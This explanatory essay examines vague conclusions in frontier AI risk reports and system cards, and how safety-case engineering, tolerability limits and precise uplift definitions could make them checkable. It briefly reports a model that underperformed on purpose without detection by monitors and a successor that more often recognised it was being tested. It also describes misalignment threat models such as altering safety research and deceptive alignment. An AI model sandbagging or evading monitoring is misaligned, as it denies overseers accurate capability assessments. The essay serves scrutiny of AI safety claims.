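# Vague safety conclusions in frontier AI risk reports: "no significant uplift", "very low risk" and how they could be checked

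## Risk reports, capability evaluations and top-level claims

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. They publish assessments of whether their models could help cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The tests and arguments in each assessment are meant to establish a short conclusion, called its top-level claim.

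Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, contains a typical top-level claim: "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low". Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developers' intentions.

A catastrophe would not quite show this sentence to be false, since improbable things sometimes happen. A year without one would be an even weaker test, because it would be likely even if the true yearly chance were one in ten, which few people would call low for a catastrophe. Lesser events can also count as evidence, and some have already affected the rating. Three weeks earlier, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic had rated this risk "low rather than very low" because recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had left it less certain. But nobody can tell from the word "low" how many more incidents, or how much worse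 ones, would make the rating wrong.

The same summary also makes a claim that is easier to check. On the automation of AI research, Anthropic writes that its own measurements show no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of development. The claim depends heavily on how "sustained" and "AI-attributable" are defined, but it would be clearly false if those measurements showed a threefold acceleration over half a year after excluding other causes.

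### The documents that carry these claims

Developers reach these conclusions under a safety framework, a standing policy that sets out which dangers they track and what they will do as their models improve. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework, and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI first published in December 2023. A framework contains capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which it calls for stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as filtering conversations, checking who gets access, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft. OpenAI calls its two thresholds High and Critical.

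Developers publish a system card when they release a model. OpenAI describes its GPT-5.6 system card as an account of the work it did to understand and reduce the models' risks before deployment. Most of a card's discussion of catastrophic risk is about what the model can do in tests.

A risk report has a wider scope. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under the third version of its policy, and the company expects to publish one every three to six months. The report covers all the company's models, including those that only its staff use, and weighs safeguards together with capabilities. For each category of risk, it addresses both marginal risk, which is what Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and absolute risk, which is what the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices. The format grew out of *Anthropic's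 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

The safety case is older than any of these and comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It is a structured argument, with evidence behind each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) comes close to this form. It makes eight numbered claims, some with numbered subclaims. Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive misalignment unnoticed by Anthropic is very unlikely. Claim 7 reads, in full, "Threat modeling is sufficient".

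Developers' own staff write these documents. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are enough. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model with additional training in biology, OpenAI reports that the group approved the safeguards plan because the plan "sufficiently mitigates the associated risks of severe harm".

Outside reviewers work on terms the developer agrees to. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they used only the internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, may also request an external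 review. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

Customers, researchers and journalists read the published versions, and regulators have reason to, since Anthropic expects that its report may serve some legal requirements.

AI companies base large decisions on their safety conclusions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company restricted even internal use of that model because of its hacking ability. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies, added monitoring that alerts people who can stop a task, and paused work that did not comply. Safety conclusions also affect who may use a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model under two names. Fable has strong biological and cyber safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in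 biomedical research or cybersecurity must apply for Mythos. The broadest decision is whether to keep developing and deploying AI at all. In February, Anthropic concluded from its low risk ratings that its continued development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test". That conclusion is much weaker if the ratings mean little.

### Three areas of risk

Nearly all of these conclusions concern biological and chemical weapons, cyber attack, or autonomy.

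Anthropic distinguishes two weapons threats, each with its own capability threshold. CB-1 covers individuals or small groups with few resources who use a model to obtain a known kind of weapon. CB-2 covers better-resourced actors, such as teams with expert help, who create a novel weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did.

The most explicit threshold for cyber attack is OpenAI's Critical level. A model reaches it if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. Anthropic tests for cyber abilities in its system cards but leaves them out of the core threat models in its risk reports. Mowshowitz finds that omission odd, though he understands the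 argument that cyber attacks are not catastrophic enough on their own.

Autonomy covers two different risks. First, a misaligned model with wide access inside a company or government might tamper with that organization's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Second, models might automate AI research and speed it up. Anthropic argues that a large enough speedup could upset the balance of power between nations even if people remain in control of the models. OpenAI tracks this second risk as AI Self-Improvement.

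The table compares recent conclusions from the two companies. The GPT-6.2 Astra conclusions come from OpenAI's November 2026 system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

| Area | Anthropic on Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenAI on GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Treats it as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities | Meets the High threshold |
| Cyber attack | "No indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities" | Meets the Critical threshold |
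| Automation of AI research | Far from substituting for Anthropic's researchers | Meets the High threshold |

A top-level claim such as "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low" is about what is likely to happen in the world, which depends on the model's abilities, its inclinations, its users and its safeguards. Capability evaluations cover only the first of these, so it takes several further inferences to get from their results to the top-level claim.

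### From a test score to a verdict

In a risk report, a capability evaluation tests a model for abilities that could cause serious harm. The testers assemble a set of tasks, choose a version of the model and the tools it may use, and score the results. They compare the scores with those of human experts or earlier models, or with a rule-out threshold. If the model scores below that threshold, the developer concludes that it lacks the dangerous ability.

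Evaluation results depend heavily on which version of the model is tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside biological assessment that began on October 26, about three weeks before the model's release. SecureBio tested one variant with no biological safeguards, one without the separate classifiers that filter biological content, and others with the full set of safeguards that public users would face. Tests without safeguards measure the model's ability, while tests with the full set measure how much of that ability a user could reach.

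The inference from score to capability is shaky because most tests stand in for something that nobody can safely test. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of three such tests:

- Bio-Probe asks the model for the probability that an experiment will support a given hypothesis. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics.
- EUREKA-Bench asks the model to invent methods for prediction tasks in computational biology. OpenAI regards methods that are both novel and accurate as a "useful proxy" for a kind of scientific creativity that might open the way to dangerous research.
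- A test by Sequitur Research has the model modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory.

A model could do well on all three and still be of little use to someone dealing with a contaminated culture in a real lab. It could also be more capable than its scores suggest. When testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, OpenAI found that it could underperform on purpose without the monitors detecting it. According to Mowshowitz's account of OpenAI's findings, Astra's successor showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Sometimes there is no new score. To judge whether GPT-Rosalind-5.5 could speed up AI research, OpenAI relied on its earlier assessment of GPT-5.5, reasoning that the additional training data was unrelated to that ability.

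When the evidence leaves a capability in doubt, the developer needs a rule for whether to treat the model as having it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. By September 3 it was saying that GPT-6 Astra "meets our Critical threshold". This is a stronger claim, because "cannot rule out" describes the state of the evidence and can be true of a model that turns out to be harmless.

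How much real-world harm a capability leads to depends on how many people would try to cause harm, what they could have done anyway with the internet or another company's model, what else they would need, and what would stop them. Much the same capability can therefore pose quite different levels of danger. For example, SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with the classifiers off rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with production safeguards had refused throughout.

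The last inference, from harm to a verdict, requires a tolerability level, which is an amount of remaining risk that somebody has declared acceptable in advance. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". "Sufficiently" implies such a level but doesn't specify it.

Uncertainty also compounds when estimates are multiplied together. Suppose an analyst multiplies estimates of the number of people who would attempt an attack, the share who would get past the safeguards, and the increase in each one's chance of success. If each estimate could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the product could be off by a factor of 27. Two analysts with the same test data could reach results hundreds of times apart, and both might call the risk "low".

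### Vague, false and poorly supported claims

A conclusion at the end of this chain can go wrong in three ways that are easy to run together.

A top-level claim can be so vague that people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether it holds. On June 25, 2026, Anthropic corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, changing the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the card. A reader could have found the mistake by comparing the summary with the body, but it is hard to think of a fact about the models that would have revealed it.

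Records can show whether a safeguard was running, but it is much harder to establish whether an overall risk verdict was false. In its February report, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers among the protections on its more capable models. Six months later, it disclosed a gap in them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the gap lasted 11 months and that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict. If Anthropic had kept that verdict, arguing that its contractors were unlikely to be building weapons, nobody could have refuted it from the wording alone.

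A top-level claim can also be true without enough evidence to support it. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk from misalignment in Anthropic's models was probably low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. Yet they called the August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

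This report focuses on vagueness partly because it is hard to show that a vague claim is false or unsupported. A false claim can go uncorrected for years if no observation counts against it. The evidence a claim needs also depends on how much it asserts, so it is impossible to judge whether a vague claim has enough support. For example, a developer might describe a filter's failure rate as "low". If that means less than one in a hundred, about 300 independent attempts without a failure give 95% confidence. If it means less than one in a million, testers need about three million such attempts. METR's reviewers assessed the August report by whether it confidently ruled out misalignment, while Anthropic concluded only that the risk was low. The evidence fell short of METR's standard, but whether it was enough for Anthropic's conclusion depends on what level of risk "low" means.

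## What safety engineers require of a top-level claim

For decades, safety engineers have tried to settle what a claim means before they judge the evidence for it. The UK's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, have since adopted it.

### The parts of a checkable claim

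Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a safety case must by definition make a convincing argument that "a system is safe for a given application in a given environment". This wording alone is hardly more exact than "the risk is low", but the Ministry also defines the terms in it, and its contractors must specify the application and environment.

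A system has defined boundaries, and the contractor must record the exact configuration of each item it delivers. The operating environment is the full set of external conditions that act on the system. "Safe" means free from "unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm", so somebody has to decide which levels those are. Harm covers death, injury and damage to health. The contractor must identify the hazards and keep an up-to-date log of them throughout the contract.

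A claim also needs a period of validity, which the definition doesn't mention. The probability of an accident means little until the reader knows whether it is per flight, per year or over the life of a fleet. Systems, their users and their surroundings also change, and the Ministry has contractors maintain and refine the safety case throughout their contract.

That makes six parts for a top-level claim to fix. The table fills them in for an imaginary control system on a factory press.

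| Part | What the claim must fix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Which version, with which components | Version 3 of the control software, with its sensors and guard |
| Property | Which kind of harm the system avoids | Serious injury to the operator |
| Hazards | Which potential sources of harm the claim covers | The press closing while the guard is open |
| Operating environment | Who uses the system, where and how | Trained operators at one factory, working alone |
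| Tolerability level | How much risk is acceptable | At most one serious injury in 10,000 years of operation |
| Period of validity | When the claim lapses | After two years, or when the software changes |

Evidence could show that this claim is false. Suppose the factory's log records that the press closed three times last year with its guard open. If that rate is typical, the claim is true only if the chance that the operator's hand was inside was below one in 30,000 each time. Few engineers would accept such a low figure without a very good explanation.

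The Ministry calls such a log entry counter-evidence, meaning evidence that could refute a specific safety claim. Contractors must do engineering work that is "capable of detecting counter-evidence", so collecting only results that agree with the claim isn't enough. They must also show that each safety requirement is correct and unambiguous, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a result counted against it.

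Contractors may use qualitative estimates where they can't practicably quantify the likelihood or severity of an accident, provided they justify the estimates and the Ministry agrees. They must also record their assumptions and judgements so that somebody else can reconstruct the estimate. A contractor could rate a risk as "low", but would have to show how it arrived at that rating.

### Attaching definitions to a short claim

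A sentence that spelled out all six parts would be hard to read, so engineers usually keep the top-level claim short and attach the rest to it using one of two notations.

Goal Structuring Notation represents an argument as a diagram. Claims, called goals, appear in boxes, with supporting claims below them and evidence at the bottom. Tim Kelly, who set out an early version in his doctoral thesis, added separate context boxes that either state background information or point to a document that fully defines a term.

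In a typical diagram from *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role*, the top-level goal is that a control system "is acceptably safe to operate". One context box covers the system's operating role, and another covers its definition. A lower goal is that all identified hazards "have been eliminated or sufficiently mitigated", and its context box refers to a list of tolerability targets. The evidence includes formal verification (a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification) and fault tree analysis (which traces the combinations of failures that could lead to a hazard).

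"Sufficiently mitigated" is no more precise than OpenAI's statement that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk, but it has targets attached. If the target for one hazard were at most once in a million years, and the fault tree analysis gave a rate of once in 100,000 years, the goal would be false regardless of how anyone interpreted "sufficiently".

The UK Ministry of Defence warns against leaving out the context boxes. According to its *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, "System X is acceptably Safe" is a less powerful claim than one that adds "to operate within Operating Concept Y", and the author must then say what Operating Concept Y is. Each goal should be a single statement that is either true or false. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) lists vagueness among the common errors.

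The other notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence, puts an explicit argument between each claim and whatever supports it. Authors usually write the context into the claims themselves. They can also replace a loose claim with a more exact one, a step called concretion. For the factory press, "the control system is acceptably safe" might become "version 3 causes at most one serious injury in 10,000 years of operation at this factory". They then add a side claim explaining why the exact version is a fair reading of the loose one. A critic who thinks minor injuries should count too can challenge that step without disputing the test results.

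The Ministry cautions that a poorly made diagram in either notation can give "an unrealistic impression of rigour", and that reviewers find it harder to notice an omission than to check what is in front of them. A hazard that nobody thought of will not appear in the diagram, so reviewers may miss it too.

### How much risk is tolerable

Engineers define risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. A machine that bruises somebody every week and a chemical plant that might explode once in 10,000 years could both be tolerable, or both be intolerable. To decide whether a risk is tolerable, somebody has to set a limit on how often harm of a given severity may happen.

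The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, published such limits in 2001 in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which sorts risks into three regions. Unacceptable risks are normally ruled out whatever the benefits. Tolerable risks are worth running for the benefits if the people responsible keep them as low as reasonably practicable. Broadly acceptable risks usually need no further action. The table gives HSE's boundaries between these regions.

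| Risk | Boundary | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Death of an individual worker | Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 |
| Death of a member of the public who bears the risk "in the wider interest of society" | Unacceptable above | 1 in 10,000 |
| Death of any individual, worker or public | Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One accident that kills 50 or more people, from a single major industrial activity | Intolerable above | 1 in 5,000 |

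HSE describes a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death as "a very low level of risk". Anthropic has also used "very low", but its readers, unlike HSE's, don't know what number the phrase refers to.

The upper limits are lenient. In 1999/2000, the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 13,000 for workers in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), and 1 in 21,000 in construction. HSE writes that the limits "rarely bite", because public concern usually forces action well before a risk reaches them. It also stresses that they are guidelines to apply with common sense.

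The 50-death limit is closer to what AI developers have to decide, because limits on individual risk apply equally to scattered deaths and a single catastrophe. Suppose a technology gives each of 60 million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year. It could cause about 60 separate deaths a year, or it could have a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all 60 million together. Each person's risk is the same, but hardly anyone would regulate the two cases in the same way.

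HSE based the 50-death limit on the case of Canvey Island, on the Thames, where a cluster of industrial installations posed a danger to people living nearby. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. The limit therefore rests on a political decision, informed by engineering, about which risks to accept.

HSE says that the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit even the risk of a dam bursting. For larger accidents at such installations, inspectors have assumed that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, a rule described in HSE's since-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. On that assumption, an accident killing 1,000 or more people would be intolerable above 1 in 100,000 per year, and one killing a million or more above 1 in 100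 million. These figures give a sense of how strict a limit on catastrophes might be, though HSE did not propose them for AI.

The people responsible for a risk in the tolerable region must meet the limit and also reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The legal test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, which HSE quotes in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Those responsible must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

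In its withdrawn guidance, HSE turned this into two questions for the operator of a hazardous site: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" Answering the second can involve arithmetic. Suppose a new valve would prevent an average of 0.01 deaths a year for 20 years, or 0.2 deaths in total. At the £1.65 million per death that HSE used in 2008, the benefit is £330,000. HSE mentioned a suggestion that costs might have to reach ten times the benefit before they were grossly disproportionate. An operator near the upper limit of tolerable risk might therefore have to fit the valve even if it cost £3 million.

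A critic can refute a claim that a risk is ALARP by finding an affordable precaution that the operator should have taken, even if nobody knows the exact size of the risk. But such a claim does not establish that the remaining risk is tolerable, and the Ministry of Defence requires risks to be both ALARP and tolerable. It also reserves that judgement for an accountable person with the power to make safety decisions, so a contractor cannot make it merely by writing the safety case. Anthropic and OpenAI each write their own assessments and also decide how much risk to accept.

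Once engineers have a limit for the whole system, they have to work out what it requires of each part. One method uses safety integrity levels. Suppose a pressure vessel would burst once in ten years without a relief valve, and the tolerable rate is once in 10,000 years. The valve then has to reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000. The safety integrity level indicates how dependable the valve must be to achieve this, and an industry standard sets out how to design and test for that level. ISO 26262 defines a version of these levels for cars.

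Feakins and colleagues see a possible parallel between safety integrity levels and the safety levels in AI developers' frameworks. However, developers set their own levels and tie them to what a model can do, whereas safety integrity levels start from a judgement about how much risk needs to be removed.

### Paper safety and the Nimrod

A safety case can have all the right parts and still be worthless. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. Two years earlier, BAE Systems had presented its safety case for the aircraft as complete.

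Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his Nimrod Review of 2009. The people who worked on it assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, and they saw their task as documenting this. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

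Thirty years of successful flying is good evidence against a frequent danger but weak evidence against a rare one. The team could have found the rare danger only by looking for reasons to think the aircraft was unsafe. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that skip this search and become bureaucratic exercises in confirming a conclusion.

A more precise top-level claim wouldn't have stopped the team from being complacent. But the document's structure let readers count the open hazards and see that the argument was unfinished, which they couldn't have done with a one-sentence assurance that the Nimrod was safe.

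### Do AI safety cases meet these requirements?

Feakins and Habli work on the safety of autonomous systems at the University of York, where Morgan teaches law. The three examined 13 documents on AI safety cases, most of them research papers and the rest from companies. They argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the engineering behind it.

Researchers often justify AI safety cases by pointing to their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues note that this justification works only if AI safety cases also use those industries' methods. The missing method that concerns them most is safety work throughout development. Aircraft engineers can cite their design decisions as well as test flights to argue that a plane is safe. In the AI papers, the developer typically argues after training that it has tested the model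 and found no unacceptable danger. Feakins and colleagues would also want to know what the developer did earlier, such as whether it removed text about weapons from the training data.

Feakins and colleagues also find that AI researchers differ on what counts as a hazard. One group covers only catastrophes that cause "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". Another counts a model's ability to help create weapons as a hazard. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage passes some threshold, and who decides.

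This objection conflates hazards, which are potential sources of harm of any size, with damage thresholds, which limit the harms a particular claim covers. A developer can reasonably write a safety case about catastrophes alone if it tells readers that the claim excludes smaller harms. A threshold of "thousands of deaths" does this fairly clearly. But Feakins and colleagues are right that the developer shouldn't be the only one to choose the threshold.

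Feakins and colleagues' complaint about timing applies better to the research papers than to developers' current practice. Anthropic's regular risk reports also cover models in internal use, and OpenAI restricted its own staff's work with GPT-6 Astra. Neither practice amounts to designing out hazards from the start, but both go beyond a single check before release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some of the papers also discuss earlier stages of development.

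The comparison with aircraft also has limits. Engineers can calculate roughly how much load a wing will bear from its design, but developers cannot work out a model's dangerous abilities from its design, so their safety argument has to rely more on tests. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for frontier AI.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) make their strongest criticism about acceptable risk. They report that a published template for an AI safety case has the top-level claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The meaning of that claim depends on what counts as "unacceptable". They suggest that a developer could instead state the probability of harm above a given number of deaths or dollars.

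Developers' own policies had the same gap. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dating from December 2023 to March 2025, and found that none stated how much remaining risk the company would accept. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, who wrote the paper, expect superintelligence to end in disaster if anyone builds it with today's understanding, but readers who disagree can still check the finding about the frameworks against the documents. Anthropic, at least, has since replaced the version they reviewed.

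Feakins and colleagues also leave open how much risk to tolerate. They write that regulators, users and developers need to decide this. The top-level goal in their example is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". They attach definitions to this goal, as good practice requires, but its wording sets no tolerable level of risk. Read literally, it means the system will never lead to a catastrophe, which no amount of testing could establish. The example then covers two "hazardous events", deceptive alignment (a model only appearing to share its developers' aims) and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By the paper's own definitions, the second is a hazard rather than a hazardous event, because it is only a potential source of harm.

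They also write that if a model has even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the severity appears to be infinite, and they propose ALARP to deal with this. But ALARP compares the cost of a precaution with its benefit. If the severity were infinite, any precaution that made extinction slightly less likely would have infinite benefit. No finite cost could be grossly disproportionate to that, so a developer would have to keep adding precautions forever. To avoid this, somebody has to put a finite value on the harm or decide what probability of it is tolerable.

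Even after a level is set, developers would still have to show that a model meets it. Barrett and colleagues examined a small fragment of a cyber safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the power of seven is about 0.95. They doubt that developers could reach such confidence in components that involve judgements about uncertain future events, and a complete safety case would have many more components.

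Other industries can use standards to decide how much assurance is enough. For example, a carmaker that follows ISO 26262 doesn't have to work out for itself how much testing a braking system needs. Feakins and colleagues concede that frontier AI has no established standards that could supply such requirements, and call this one of the most significant challenges for AI safety cases. Barrett and colleagues also observe that AI developers must decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

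This is why developers have no agreed level to cite, but they can still state their own. A company could publish the highest yearly probability of catastrophe it would accept and define what it counts as a catastrophe. Critics might call the number far too high, but they would know exactly which number and definition they were disputing.

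## Uplift for whom, towards what and compared with what

Even if a developer published the highest yearly probability of catastrophe it would accept, it would still have to work out how much its model adds to the probability of a catastrophe. For biological and chemical weapons, developers usually describe this contribution as uplift, meaning how much using the model improves a person's ability to do something harmful.

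No one can check a claim about uplift unless it specifies an actor, a task and a baseline. The actor is whoever uses the model, such as a novice, a trained biologist or a state weapons team. The task might be writing a plan, completing a single laboratory step or producing a finished weapon. The baseline is what the actor could have done without the model, perhaps with the internet, an older model, a rival developer's model or an expert's help.

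Developers sometimes leave out part of the comparison or switch standards between sentences. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet "provide uplift to already well-resourced actors" who wanted to produce novel weapons, and that it could not give novices "enough assistance to develop such weapons". Neither claim includes a baseline. Read literally, the claim about well-resourced actors would be false if the model saved them an hour on a literature search. The claim about novices would be true even if the model helped them a great deal, as long as they still could not develop a weapon.

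### One trial, several answers

In a hypothetical trial, novices and trained biologists work on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous organism. Each participant writes a plan for experts to grade, then attempts one difficult laboratory step. The success rates in the table are invented.

| Participants and tools | Acceptable plan | Laboratory step |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, internet only | 10% | 2% |
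| Novices, internet and a rival's model | 39% | 3% |
| Novices, internet and the new model | 40% | 3% |
| Biologists, internet only | 85% | 70% |
| Biologists, internet and the new model | 86% | 71% |

The developer could truthfully report that the new model makes novices four times as likely to produce an acceptable plan, that it adds almost nothing to what a rival already offers, or that it barely helps trained biologists. A reader who saw only one of these statements would have a poor idea of what the trial found.

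The choice of actor matters because actors start with different abilities. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, depicts each actor on a ladder with some rungs already in place. AI adds rungs, and those still missing keep the actor from causing harm. A state team may have nearly every rung already, so a model adds little. A complete novice may gain many rungs and still not reach the top. The same help could be decisive for someone in between who lacks only one skill.

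The choice of task probably explains much of a disagreement about models from 2024. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology. Eight months later, Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluded that three models from 2024, including OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. They found that the models, in dialogues, gave accurate instructions for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

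Brent and McKelvey tested the written guidance that ChatGPT-4o gives. Many biosecurity assessments assume that a novice with good instructions would still lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in a laboratory and struggle to write down. Brent and McKelvey dispute this, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. That case is some evidence that a determined person can learn difficult techniques without the usual training. But making explosives is different from growing viruses, and a dialogue with a model can't measure how often a novice would succeed in the laboratory, so the two sides could still disagree about that rate even if they agreed about everything ChatGPT-4o wrote.

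Researchers need a comparison group as a baseline. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for precise threat models and for studies with "clear control variables", partly because a model's impressive answer may also be available through a search engine. In the invented trial, the novices' measured uplift from the new model would differ greatly depending on whether the comparison group had only the internet or a rival's model as well.

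### What the developers' thresholds fix

The table compares the capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* with those in OpenAI's framework.

| Threshold | Operative words | Actor | Task | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | "significantly help" | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Create or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon, and deploy it | None stated |
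| Anthropic, novel weapons | "functionally substitute for" scarce expertise | A team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs | Everything from design to deployment | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known threat | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | "enable", or no human intervention | An expert, or the model with laboratory equipment | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the production cycle of a regulated or novel one | None stated |

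For known weapons, both companies specify the actor fairly clearly, but Anthropic's task includes deploying the weapon, while OpenAI's stops at creating it. A model that helped novices grow a pathogen but not release it could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without clearly crossing Anthropic's. Only OpenAI states a baseline, and the word "counterfactual" indicates that this baseline is what novices could have done otherwise.

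Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is the most informative of the four. It describes work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number ("e.g., hundreds") of world-leading specialists. A tester could give a suitable team the model, withhold the specialist, and see how far the team gets on a safe substitute task. Interpreting the result would still require judgement, but the threshold specifies whom to recruit and what to compare them with.

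Anthropic (2026) also revised this threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern". In the February risk report, the threat was a weapon that could do damage far beyond COVID-19's. By July, a weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19's was enough. A February conclusion that a model lacked this capability is therefore a different claim from a September conclusion with the same wording.

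Neither threshold for known weapons defines its word for the size of the uplift, "significantly" or "meaningful". The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) assumes that about 20 million people have a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM); 0.01% of them would be 2,000 people.

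OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, repeats the High and Critical wording and adds a lower tier for models that give "minimal advantage" over public information or search engines. The framework gives no date for the search engines, and today's often include AI-written answers. A model could therefore fit two tiers at once, if it gave minimal advantage over a 2026 search engine but meaningful assistance compared with the tools of 2021.

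Three other developers took different approaches in their 2025 policies. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Read strictly, this test includes every alternative in the baseline, so a model that a rival can match would never meet it. Google DeepMind referred to actors with low to medium resources and to additional expected harm on a severe scale, which defines the actor loosely and shifts the focus from ability to consequences. xAI limited how often its model could answer restricted questions. This rate is easy to measure, but it reflects the model's safeguards and gives little information about how much an answer would help anyone.

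OpenAI's wording may soon change as well. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still rating models against the existing thresholds.

### Ratio and absolute uplift

Even with the actor, task and baseline fixed, uplift has two common measures. If an actor succeeds with probability p₀ without the model and p₁ with it, the ratio uplift is p₁ / p₀ and the absolute uplift is p₁ − p₀.

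Suppose a model raises novices' chance of success from 1% to 2.5%, and trained biologists' chance from 25% to 62.5%. Both groups become 2.5 times as likely to succeed, but the model would add 15 successes per 1,000 attempts by novices and 375 per 1,000 attempts by biologists. A developer that reported only the ratio would hide this difference, while reporting only the novices' gain of 1.5 percentage points would hide that their success rate had risen to 2.5 times its original level.

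Each measure can also miss some kinds of uplift when a developer uses it as a threshold. No probability can exceed 100%, so if actors already succeed 60% of the time, a model can multiply their success rate by at most about 1.67. If "significant" meant a doubling, no model could give these actors significant uplift. If it meant a gain of five percentage points, a model could raise a huge population's success rate from 0.1% to 1% without crossing the threshold.

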